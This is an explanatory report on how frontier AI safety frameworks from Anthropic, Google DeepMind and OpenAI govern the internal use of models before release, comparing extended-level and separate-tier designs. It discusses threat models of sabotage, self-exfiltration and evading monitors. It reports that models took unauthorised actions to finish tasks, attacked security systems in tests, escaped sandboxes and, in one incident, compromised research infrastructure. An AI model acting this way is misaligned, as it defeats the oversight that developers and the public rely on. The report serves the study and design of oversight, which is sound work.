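# Separate internal-use tiers or extended safety levels in frontier AI safety frameworks

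## Frontier safety frameworks and the use of models before release

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model abilities would call for special precautions and what those precautions would be. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their time. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published such a policy, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The frameworks deal mostly with a few extreme harms. Developers largely agree on including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own in ways people did not intend, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose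 members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Developers also use these models internally. They start using the strongest ones weeks or months before customers get access, and they never release some of them. The early frameworks dealt mainly with release, so developers have since had to decide how to cover the period before it.

### How the if-then structure works

Most frameworks centre on a conditional commitment. If a model reaches a described level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further. This form suits dangers that do not exist yet, because a developer can decide its response in advance and hold off on heavy safeguards until tests show they are needed.

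The developer first works out how a model might contribute to a catastrophe and which abilities that would take. It then tests its models for those abilities as they grow. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, planned to test every three months and after every fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning well before a model reached the real threshold, with a sixfold margin, so that training could continue during testing. If a model triggered the warning and the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. If not, it would pause training and look more closely at the risk. The Frontier Model Forum describes a further judgement, made once safeguards are in place, about whether the protected model is safe enough to train further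 or to deploy.

Many frameworks set out these pairs of threshold and safeguard in a table. Anthropic's 2023 table had a row for each AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Here is the ASL-3 row, simplified and cut down to the part about misuse:

| Capability threshold | Security safeguards | Deployment safeguards |
|---|---|---|
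| Access to the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse | Protect the stored weights so that non-state attackers are unlikely to steal them and a state could do so only at significant expense | Detect misuse automatically, control use by staff, respond quickly to jailbreaks, and have experts try to draw dangerous help from the model |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and Anthropic estimated that a thief could almost certainly train away its refusals for less than 1 per cent of the original training cost. Security safeguards are therefore needed as soon as a dangerous model exists, even if no one is using it. Deployment safeguards limit the harm a model can do in use, for instance by restricting access or catching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the model's refusals. METR found commitments to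 weight security in eleven of the twelve frameworks and to deployment safeguards in all twelve.

### Why the first frameworks centred on release

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* on 18 December 2023, and Google published its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which covers Google DeepMind's models, in 2024.

The focus on release is plainest in OpenAI's wording. OpenAI graded models on a four-step scale (low, medium, high, critical), once before safeguards and once after. It could keep developing a model that still scored "high" after safeguards, but it could not deploy it. A footnote defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact", so the limit on deployment did not apply to a model used only by OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI did promise tighter security for any model that scored "high" before safeguards, and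 this might include restricting access to a short list of people.

Google drew up separate scales of security and deployment measures for models that reach its capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The deployment scale had four steps, and only the top two covered internal use. At the third step, Google gave automated monitoring and logging of large-scale internal deployments as an example of protection. The fourth called for highly restricted and monitored internal use, and Google described how to reach that step technically as an open research problem.

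This emphasis makes sense given what the developers feared at the time. Many of the thresholds described help that a model might give to a malicious person, and a developer has far more customers than employees. Harm from the model's own actions seemed more remote. Anthropic judged that a model at ASL-3 was unlikely to overcome even simple measures against stealing its own weights, and Google left protection against "misaligned AI", systems that act adversarially against humans, to a later version of its framework. Internal use needs few rules if the staff are trustworthy and the model is too weak to do much damage by itself, but models have become much more capable since then.

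However, the heading of the deployment column in Anthropic's first policy covered both internal and external use. At ASL-3, Anthropic committed to logging model inputs and outputs in all internal use, keeping the logs for at least 30 days, and monitoring them for harmful use and for unexpected attempts by AI systems to act in the real world. The idea of attaching internal-use rules to an existing capability level therefore dates back to the earliest frameworks. All three developers have since rewritten their policies, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026.

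### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. External deployment means making the model available to anyone outside, whether a few chosen partners or the whole public.

Training and safety testing also take place inside the company, but they differ from internal deployment in how the model's output is used. In training, the developer scores the model's answers in order to change the model. In a safety test, the developer uses the answers as evidence about the model. Once staff deploy the model internally, the code it writes goes into the company's systems, and the data it generates may be used to train the next model. These categories overlap in practice, because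 Anthropic's 2023 policy counted testing and some kinds of training as "internal usage" for logging purposes, and developers learn a good deal about a model's behaviour from the first weeks of ordinary work with it.

Some researchers find the definition too narrow. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internally deployed models by the tasks they do. It includes models that the public can also use, on the grounds that a model may help to build its successor just as much after release as before. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) covers unreleased models and only those released models that run inside the company with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The narrow definition works for deciding what a developer must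 do before release, but a rule based on it alone would stop applying on release day while the sensitive work continued.

According to Charnock and colleagues, this work includes AI research, machine learning engineering, safety research, generating training data, evaluating other models, and maintaining the infrastructure on which the developer trains and serves its models. They cite OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. An agent here is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a command line, often with nobody watching each step.

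The fullest developer account of internal use concerns Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes wide use in research, model training, security and building safeguards, both with and without frequent human involvement. Staff ran the model extensively as an autonomous agent, including on work that used the company's computing resources. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but Anthropic concluded that it still had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, and that access limits alone could not rule out any of them.

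Staff may also have a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the safeguards that make the ordinary version refuse harmful requests. Developers have good reason to keep one, because testers can't tell how much a model knows about viruses if it refuses to answer, so a test on the ordinary version can understate the danger. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in trials that measured how far the model could help people with difficult virology. In the wrong hands, that version would be more dangerous than any model the public can buy, and a deployment safeguard that consists of training the model to refuse would not prevent its misuse.

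### The Mythos Preview timeline

Delaney and colleagues state that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Anthropic's dates support this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the announcement, the first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, exactly six weeks later. "At least" is sensible because the February date marks the start of widespread use, and smaller groups may have worked with the model earlier.

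Before opening the model to staff, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. This was the company's first such review, and it was meant to provide some assurance that the model would not cause damage when it interacted with internal infrastructure. In April, Anthropic gave a limited set of partners, including organisations that maintain important software, access to the model for defensive cybersecurity work only. Anthropic decided against general release largely because of the model's cyber capabilities, and noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required that decision.

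The period of internal use before release varies and can exceed six weeks. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI spent roughly six months using GPT-4 internally and testing its safety before launch, and that this period has tended to shorten since. Some models may stay internal indefinitely. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model that its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, but that it had no plans to release. A framework that required deployment safeguards only at release would never require them for such a model.

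### Risks of internal use

The models AI companies use internally tend to be more capable than those they release. Fewer outsiders examine these models, which may have access to training systems, unpublished code and security controls. Four risks recur in the literature.

- **Sabotage:** a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of later models.
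- **Misuse by insiders:** an employee or contractor could turn a powerful model, perhaps a helpful-only one, to a cyberattack or the development of a biological weapon.
- **Theft:** an insider, or the model itself, could copy the weights out of the company, after which none of the developer's deployment safeguards would apply.
- **Research that outruns oversight:** AI systems could speed up AI research until people can no longer check the work or prepare for the models that come out of it.

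Internal use does not raise all of these risks equally. Delaney and colleagues think that outside hackers would find a model in internal use no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder, so the added danger of theft comes mostly from people and models already inside the company. Security safeguards already address part of that danger, since they apply to stored weights. Sabotage and runaway research are harder to fit into a framework built around customers, because both can happen without any customer having access.

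Anthropic has so far judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be small but rising. In April 2026 it rated the overall risk from misaligned action by Mythos Preview as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model do things it should not have done in order to finish difficult tasks. The company had also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and conceded that this level of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. By August the company had raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", Axios reported, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

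Anthropic concluded in April that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold for dramatically accelerating research, which it describes as compressing two years of progress into one. It was less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Four months later, it saw signs that its models were getting better at automated research and development.

A developer can make its framework cover this period in two ways. In the extended-level design, it adds internal-use requirements to its existing capability levels, so that a model at a given ASL or CCL needs certain protections inside the company as well as on release. In the separate-tier design, it gives internal use its own thresholds, obligations and approval step. The choice depends on which design makes it clearer what a developer must do before its staff and agents start work with a new model, leaves fewer loopholes,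 and fits better with the tables of security and deployment safeguards already in frameworks.

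## What separates the two designs

Any rule about internal use has five parts: what triggers it, which uses it covers, what it requires, who approves, and when the duty begins. In a hypothetical example, once a model scores above 70 on the company's AI research tests, staff may run it as an agent only under automated monitoring, and the head of safety must agree before they start. The trigger is a score above 70. The rule covers agentic use but not ordinary chat. It requires monitoring, the head of safety approves, and the duty begins before the first agentic use.

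An extended-level framework has one list of capability thresholds for all uses, while a separate-tier framework has thresholds for internal use alone. The two designs typically fill in the five parts like this:

| Part of the rule | Extended-level design | Separate-tier design |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A capability threshold that also governs release | A threshold for internal use alone, or one that depends on the kind of use |
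| Uses covered | Internal use alongside release | Internal use, sometimes split into riskier and safer kinds |
| Requirement | An internal entry beside the release safeguards | A list of safeguards written for internal use |
| Approver | Usually whoever approves a release | Often a separate official or board |
| Start | When the existing level takes effect | Before staff begin the use |

Mixed forms are common. In their report on internal deployment, Stix and colleagues recommend extending companies' existing thresholds, which is the extended-level approach. They also want an independent board to decide whether each highly advanced system should be used internally at all, which is a feature of a separate tier.

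### Capability, risk and usage thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, while a risk threshold states how much harm is acceptable and at what likelihood. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a limit on how far an AI system may raise the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Other industries already use such limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

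Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, since harm is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risk from an AI model reliably. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. They therefore advise developers to choose a risk threshold, work out which capabilities would push the risk past it, and rely mainly on thresholds for those capabilities when making decisions.

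This method can turn one risk threshold into two capability thresholds, one for internal use and one for external use. Suppose a developer will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model sabotages the training of its successors. A model might reach that limit at a research score of 50 if it can edit the training code, but not until 70 if it only answers customers' questions. A shared capability threshold would suit both uses only if they reached the risk limit at the same score.

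The internal threshold can be higher than the external one. The risk that someone uses a model to build a weapon depends partly on how many strangers have access to it, so a company with a small, vetted staff could argue for setting its weapons threshold higher for internal use than for external use.

A usage threshold depends on how people use a model and what it can access, as well as on what it can do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how the context of use changes a system's effects, a weakness that usage thresholds address. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes a trigger of this kind for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A model can come to meet that description when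 an engineer gives it new access, even if its abilities have not changed since the last test.

To apply a usage threshold, a developer needs a way to describe use. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) suggests three headings. The deployment context is the task and the environment in which the system works. Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, and permissions are what it is authorized to do with them. The playbook concentrates on these external factors because researchers still understand little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. A company that keeps good records also knows more about the access it has granted than about abilities it must infer from tests.

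### A framework as a function

To state the difference between the designs exactly, we can treat a framework as a function R(c, u), where c is a model's capabilities, represented as a list of test scores, and u is the setting in which people use it. The function gives the safeguards the developer must have in place. In the simplest case, u has two values, internal and external, but a framework can draw finer distinctions. Google's April 2026 framework, for example, separates external deployment, high-risk internal deployment and further development.

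If u is fixed and one score rises, the required safeguards change only when that score reaches a threshold, which we call a change point.

In the extended-level design, the change points are the same for every u. The developer works out the model's level from c alone, and then looks up the safeguards for that level and that use:

R(c, u) = M(level(c), u)

Here M is the safeguard table. Each row is a level and each column is a use, so internal and external safeguards can differ a great deal even though they change at the same scores. Anthropic's 2024 revision of its ASL-3 deployment rules worked this way. The company had to put general-access systems through intensive red-teaming (attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards), but it could rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use.

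In the separate-tier design, level(c) is no longer enough to find the row. Internal use may have a change point at 50 where release has one at 70, or the change point may move with the details of u. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule under which the capability at which monitoring begins depends on what the company is doing with the model. OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol. It extended monitoring to every use of its Astra model with tools only after it decided in August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities.

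R does not record who approves, so two companies can have the same R and still make decisions very differently. The starting time can go into u if u includes the stage a model has reached (training, testing, internal deployment or release). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties duties to these stages. It requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before deployment at the High threshold, and also during development at Critical, whatever the company's plans for deployment.

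METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written as if by an imaginary developer, has a similar split within a single cyber tier. The developer must be able to protect the weights from most malicious attackers before it develops a model that reaches the tier, but it must have identity checks in place for users of the advanced cyber abilities only before it deploys the model externally.

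### When the designs are equivalent

Sometimes the choice of design makes no difference to what a developer must do. Here is a small invented framework of the extended-level kind, with a single score:

| Score | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | Ordinary controls | Ordinary controls |
| 60 to 79 | Logs of all prompts | Refusal training |
| 80 and above | Logs and a named list of users | Refusal training and identity checks |

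A developer can copy the score column and split the extended-level table into an internal framework and a release framework, both with thresholds at 60 and 80. The result is a separate-tier framework in form, but the developer looks up the same safeguards as before for every c and u, so R has not changed. Conversely, a developer can join an internal framework and a release framework that have the same thresholds along their shared score column to get an extended-level table.

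The argument holds only if the thresholds coincide, every cell holds a requirement that differs from the one above it, the trigger depends on c alone, and the same people approve at the same time. Under those conditions, the two designs differ only in layout.

Whether a framework has a separate internal-use tier depends on where its safeguards change, not on how many tables or documents it uses. A drafter can put almost any framework into one table, even when the thresholds for internal use and release differ. If internal use has a threshold at 50 and release has one at 60, the table needs an extra row for scores from 50 to 59, where the release cell repeats the entry above. The result looks like an extended-level framework, but it still contains an internal tier because only the internal-use safeguards change at 50.

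### What makes the difference real

Having different thresholds for internal use and release matters for any model that falls between them. If the internal threshold is 50 and the release threshold is 70, a model that scores 60 needs protections inside the company but none on release. A framework with extended safety levels can't produce that combination without in effect adding an internal threshold. A developer that considers internal use more dangerous than release therefore has a substantive reason to want a separate tier.

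A trigger based on use matters because staff can change how a model is used much faster than training changes its capability. Under a pure capability threshold, a model has the same internal requirements whether it suggests file names or runs the training cluster. A usage threshold can change those requirements on the day someone connects the model to the cluster.

A change of use can also prompt a new test without changing any requirement. In METR's template, the developer runs light evaluations before it opens a model to new teams, gives it new tools or uses it for significant internal operations. The developer uses the results to place the model in a risk tier, which determines the required safeguards. Either design could schedule evaluations this way.

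Separate approval changes who reviews a case and what they consider. A release committee weighs customers, competitors and public misuse, and it may not meet for a model the company never plans to sell. An internal-use board has to consider what the model can reach on the company's own systems. The board may approve the same safeguards a release committee would have, in which case R is the same and the benefit is that someone has checked them.

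Blank cells cause more trouble than the other differences because they are ambiguous. A blank may mean that nobody thought about internal use, or that the developer considered it and decided that ordinary controls were enough. Google explains a decision of the second kind. It requires no extra deployment safeguards for internal use at its misuse thresholds because it judges that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls deal with the danger from insiders.

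In terms of R, the reason for the blank makes no difference. If the internal cell at 60 is empty, the internal safeguards do not change at 60, so internal use has a higher threshold than release, or none. An extended-level framework with gaps is therefore not strictly extended-level, because it has different thresholds for internal and external use, possibly without anyone having chosen them.

A separate tier has the same problem if the developer forgets to write a threshold for some kind of danger. Requiring approval before staff use any new frontier model can limit the damage, because a model that meets none of the written thresholds still goes to someone who can refuse it.

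### Rules that resemble an internal tier

Companies also have what Stix and colleagues call an internal usage policy, which specifies which staff and AI systems may use a model, for what purposes and under what conditions. A security research team might have full access while the sales team has none. Such a policy controls internal use, but it is not an internal tier by itself. If the same rules apply to the company's weakest and strongest models, R has no change point.

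A tier can still require the policy as one of its safeguards. Stix and colleagues propose that a company write its thresholds, test the model against them, and then use the results to decide who gets access. Anthropic similarly recommends that once models can automate AI research, developers have an internal usage policy and controls strong enough to stop even a chief executive from getting round it.

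Thresholds for AI research are easier to confuse with an internal tier, because AI companies do most of this research themselves. Such a threshold describes an ability, like a threshold for biology or cyberattacks, and a developer can attach duties to it for internal use, release or both. An internal tier sets separate points at which safeguards for internal use change, for whichever abilities the developer thinks relevant. A framework can have a research threshold and no internal tier, or an internal tier that covers only the misuse of biology by staff.

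Some research thresholds depend partly on how a model has been used. Google sets one of its ML R&D levels at a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. A model cannot meet that description until people have used it, and most of that use will have been inside the company.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that each time a developer begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, it write a new risk report and argue that the model is safe to deploy. This trigger depends on the size of the step from earlier models rather than on a fixed score, so the score that triggers a report rises over time. A developer could add this duty under either design.

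### Three invented models

Suppose two companies test their models for help with weapons and for skill at AI research, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Both apply release safeguards at a weapons score of 60 and a research score of 70, and both protect stored weights in the same way. Their rules for internal use differ:

| | Extended-level company | Separate-tier company |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | From 60: a named list of users and logs of all prompts | From 60: the same |
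| AI research | From 70: automated monitoring, and a second reviewer for changes to training code | From 50: the same |
| Usage threshold | None | Research score of 40 or more, and the model can change training code without a person checking each change: automated monitoring and a tested way to undo the changes |
| Approval | None specific to internal use | An internal-use board, before staff start |

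Each company has the same three models. Model A is strong at AI research and weak at weapons tasks, and the company will never sell it. Model B is the helpful-only version of a model already on sale. Model C is a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training. Engineers have begun to use it for coding and let it change the training code on its own.

| Model | Weapons score | Research score | Extended-level company must have | Separate-tier company must have |
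|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 65 | Nothing new | Monitoring, a second reviewer and board approval |
| B | 65 | 35 | A named list of users and logs | The same, and board approval |
| C | 30 | 45 | Nothing new | Monitoring, a way to undo changes and board approval |

Model A falls between the research thresholds. The extended-level company could cover A by lowering its shared threshold from 70 to 50, but it would then have to put research safeguards on every product that scores above 50. If it exempted products, it would have an internal threshold of 50 under an existing level's name. If A improves to 70, the two companies will need the same safeguards and differ only in who approves. A is not for sale, which makes no difference under either company's internal rules but would matter a great deal if the research row had no internal entry.

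Both companies apply the same safeguards to Model B because their weapons thresholds are the same and both have written a requirement for internal use. The score of 65 comes from testing B itself, since the version on sale would refuse many of the questions. B does not refuse requests, so the companies have to rely on the list of users and the logs to limit misuse.

If the extended-level company's table had no internal weapons entry, any employee could use B under ordinary controls, while customers got a carefully protected version of the same model. The separate-tier company could also end up with weak internal controls. If it trusted its staff and set its internal weapons threshold at 80, B would need no list of users and no logs, and the internal tier would have produced the weaker rule.

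Model C shows what a usage threshold adds. Its research score is below both companies' ordinary research thresholds, 70 and 50, so neither applies. The separate-tier company must still act because C can change training code without a person checking each change. If its engineers only let C suggest changes, and read each one before accepting it, the usage threshold would not apply, even though C's abilities would be the same.

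C's score of 45 may also be out of date, because its training has continued since the last test. Either company could retest C before letting it edit the training code. But if the new research score were 68, the extended-level company would still have no new safeguards to put in place.

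## Internal-use requirements added to existing capability levels

Google and OpenAI add internal-use requirements to existing capability levels in their current frameworks, and Anthropic did so until February 2026. All three companies have required nearly as much for internal use as for release at some levels, and little beyond protecting the model weights at others.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published on 17 April 2026, was still the newest version Google DeepMind listed in July. OpenAI has used version 2 of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. It announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it still used the version 2 definitions to classify its Astra model.

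### Google's rules for each kind of use

Google divides its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) into two groups. The misuse levels cover models that help people cause harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The machine learning research and development (ML R&D) levels cover models that speed up or take over AI research. In April 2026, Google added two lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight.

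Once a model reaches any of these levels, Google may deploy it or develop it further only if the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards it needs depend on the use:

| Level reached | External deployment | High-risk internal deployment | Other internal use and further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse CCL, or the CBRN TCL | Deployment and security safeguards | Security safeguards | Security safeguards |
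| ML R&D CCL | Deployment and security safeguards | Deployment and security safeguards | Security safeguards |
| Oversight TCL | Deployment and security safeguards | Deployment and security safeguards | Security safeguards |

Google defines high-risk internal deployments as releases to employees for uses that could enable severe threats. It gives building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D as examples, but doesn't specify how to classify most other work.

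Google says the rows differ because of which deployments could lead to severe harm. Its background checks and access restrictions address misuse by insiders, but a model that can do AI research may cause harm while doing work an honest employee assigned it.

The lower of Google's two research levels applies when a model's use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Google may keep training a model at this level if its weights are secure enough, and employees may use it to summarise meetings. Before employees let it run machine learning experiments on its own, Google must put deployment safeguards in place and approve the remaining risk. But Google might not yet know that the model has reached this level, because it ties its full capability assessment to the first external deployment.

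The exemption for further development is the hardest part of the scheme to defend. During reinforcement learning, a model may run code and use tools many thousands of times with nobody watching each step. OpenAI counted its largest training runs of this kind among its highest-risk workloads because they can combine a very capable model with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. Google requires security safeguards during development, which it says also guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company. But a model in training could do other damage, such as breaking into a system unrelated to its weights.

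### Safety cases before high-risk internal use

For a model at a CCL, Google must support its judgement of the remaining risk with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. At the research levels, this applies to high-risk internal deployments as well as to releases. The process has five steps:

1. Google develops safeguards aimed at the capability. Its examples include limits on what the model can affect, monitoring that alerts people to problems, audits, and alignment training.
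2. It tests the safeguards and estimates the risk that remains with them in place, which it calls the residual risk.
3. It writes a safety case to support the estimate.
4. A governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. The deployment may begin only after it agrees.
5. Google may revise the case as it learns from incidents, and any material revision goes back for review.

If Google wanted to use a model to maintain the software controlling access to its training clusters, the safety case might argue that the model can't change anyone's permissions without an engineer's approval, and that monitors caught nearly all the sabotage that testers planted. A reviewer could then ask whether the testers planted only clumsy sabotage, or whether the engineers approve most requests without reading them. An employee who only asked for permission to use the model would not have to make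 claims that a reviewer could challenge.

For the misuse levels, Google may also consider what other public models can do, since a dangerous answer adds little risk if anyone can get it elsewhere. Google leaves this factor out of its list for the research levels, which makes sense for internal use because sabotage inside Google would be just as harmful even if a rival had released a similar model.

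Google does not set a figure for acceptable risk or name the body that decides, and it acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on the update, calls the new governance section thin and criticises Google's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. This weakness matters more for internal deployment than for release, because people outside Google may not know that an internal model exists.

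### Tracked Capability Levels

Google's CCLs mark capabilities that could lead to severe harm, and its TCLs mark weaker capabilities that could lead to harm Google calls significant but not severe.

The oversight TCL, Stealth and Situational Awareness, is the one that adds internal duties. It covers a model's ability to discover and use details of its own situation and to get around basic oversight. A model reaches this level when these abilities are good enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. An inconclusive assessment can therefore be enough to trigger the duties.

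Google must then periodically assess the misalignment risk, including from high-risk internal deployments. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google must add safeguards, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or automated systems check the reasoning a model writes down before it acts.

In earlier versions, Google treated misalignment as an exploratory topic, and version 3.1 set out how the company would decide whether to accept the risk. A model that is good at avoiding oversight now triggers internal-use requirements even if it has not accelerated AI research.

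A lower shared threshold also creates new duties for products, as in the example of Model A, but Google limited this burden by making the duties lighter at the lower level. There, Google does not need a safety case and can choose any security level it judges adequate, whereas it recommends specific security levels for CCLs.

Google may also accept a model at the oversight TCL because the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. This judgement relies on good behaviour in tests, which is weaker evidence for a model at this level than for a less capable one. A model that can recognise its situation and avoid oversight may be able to tell when it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

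As with the misuse CCLs, Google requires deployment safeguards at the CBRN TCL only for external deployment, not for internal use.

### OpenAI's High threshold, category by category

OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three categories. A model at High would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at Critical could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

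Besides the safeguards required before deployment, a model at High needs security controls during development. OpenAI's category table is more specific about which deployments count:

| Category | What a model at High can do | Requirements for internal use at High |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Security controls |
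| Cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets | Security controls, and safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Help OpenAI's researchers as much as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls |

In biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse for external deployment.

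Only the cybersecurity row contains safeguards written for internal deployment. OpenAI worried that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to work for a long time without direction might get around the company's monitoring and sandboxes. Sandboxes are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI could then lose the ability to track and reduce all the other risks. To meet the requirement, OpenAI might show that its oversight would detect and stop harmful actions, or that the model's permissions prevent them. The requirement took on practical importance in February 2026, when OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

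The self-improvement row is more surprising because OpenAI requires only security controls at High. It defines that threshold by how much a model helps its own researchers, so most of the relevant use is internal. OpenAI treats High mainly as a sign that its investments in safety research, operations and security must be well advanced before a model reaches Critical. Google requires deployment safeguards and a safety case for high-risk internal use at its research CCLs, although those CCLs may be harder to reach than OpenAI's High.

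In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment and thought the new version handled it far better than the old one. But he found OpenAI's proposed safeguards against misalignment inadequate. He also objected that OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment. He was particularly worried about the cyber threshold, because cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

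OpenAI's table supports him on that last point, but the framework's "research categories", which cover abilities that OpenAI studies but does not yet track formally, could eventually widen the rule. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's potential response is a report on misalignment safeguards for models at High or Critical in any tracked category. That could extend the scrutiny to biology and self-improvement, but OpenAI put off decisions about internal safeguards for this ability.

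OpenAI's testing requirements are broader than its safeguard requirements for internal use. The company must test any agent that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents deployed only internally. If an internal agent reached High capability in biology, OpenAI would have to secure it, but the category table would not require safeguards against misuse by employees.

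OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company complies with AI laws, has a similarly narrow scope. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when models circumvent oversight.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

At the Critical level, OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. It must also halt further development in all three categories until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which Version 2 did not contain.

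OpenAI first used this part of the framework for Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold.

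It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated testing environments and restricted access to networks and tools. The extended monitoring of Astra began at the same time.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 more recently published flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In trials led by experts, it also attacked a well-protected browser, escaped from its sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

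OpenAI concluded that it had to guard against malicious people using the model and against the model taking unauthorised actions itself. It noted that unauthorised action was a danger during internal development as well as after release. To assess this danger, it tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems when they faced very difficult tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when run without production safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

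The Critical threshold therefore affected OpenAI's internal work almost four weeks before release. A framework that required safeguards only for release could have left that work unchanged. But OpenAI also had another reason to slow down. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development* (2026). OpenAI linked its two-week pause in some training, including some of Astra's, to this incident. The restrictions it announced on 7 August specifically for Astra are easier to attribute to the Critical threshold.

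OpenAI's actions also did not quite match the halt in its framework. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations were running under the strictest controls, while many other workloads remained paused. If the new controls count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition for resuming some work, but it had written the standard only when a model was already close to the threshold or past it. In 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but on 18 August it described the update as future work.

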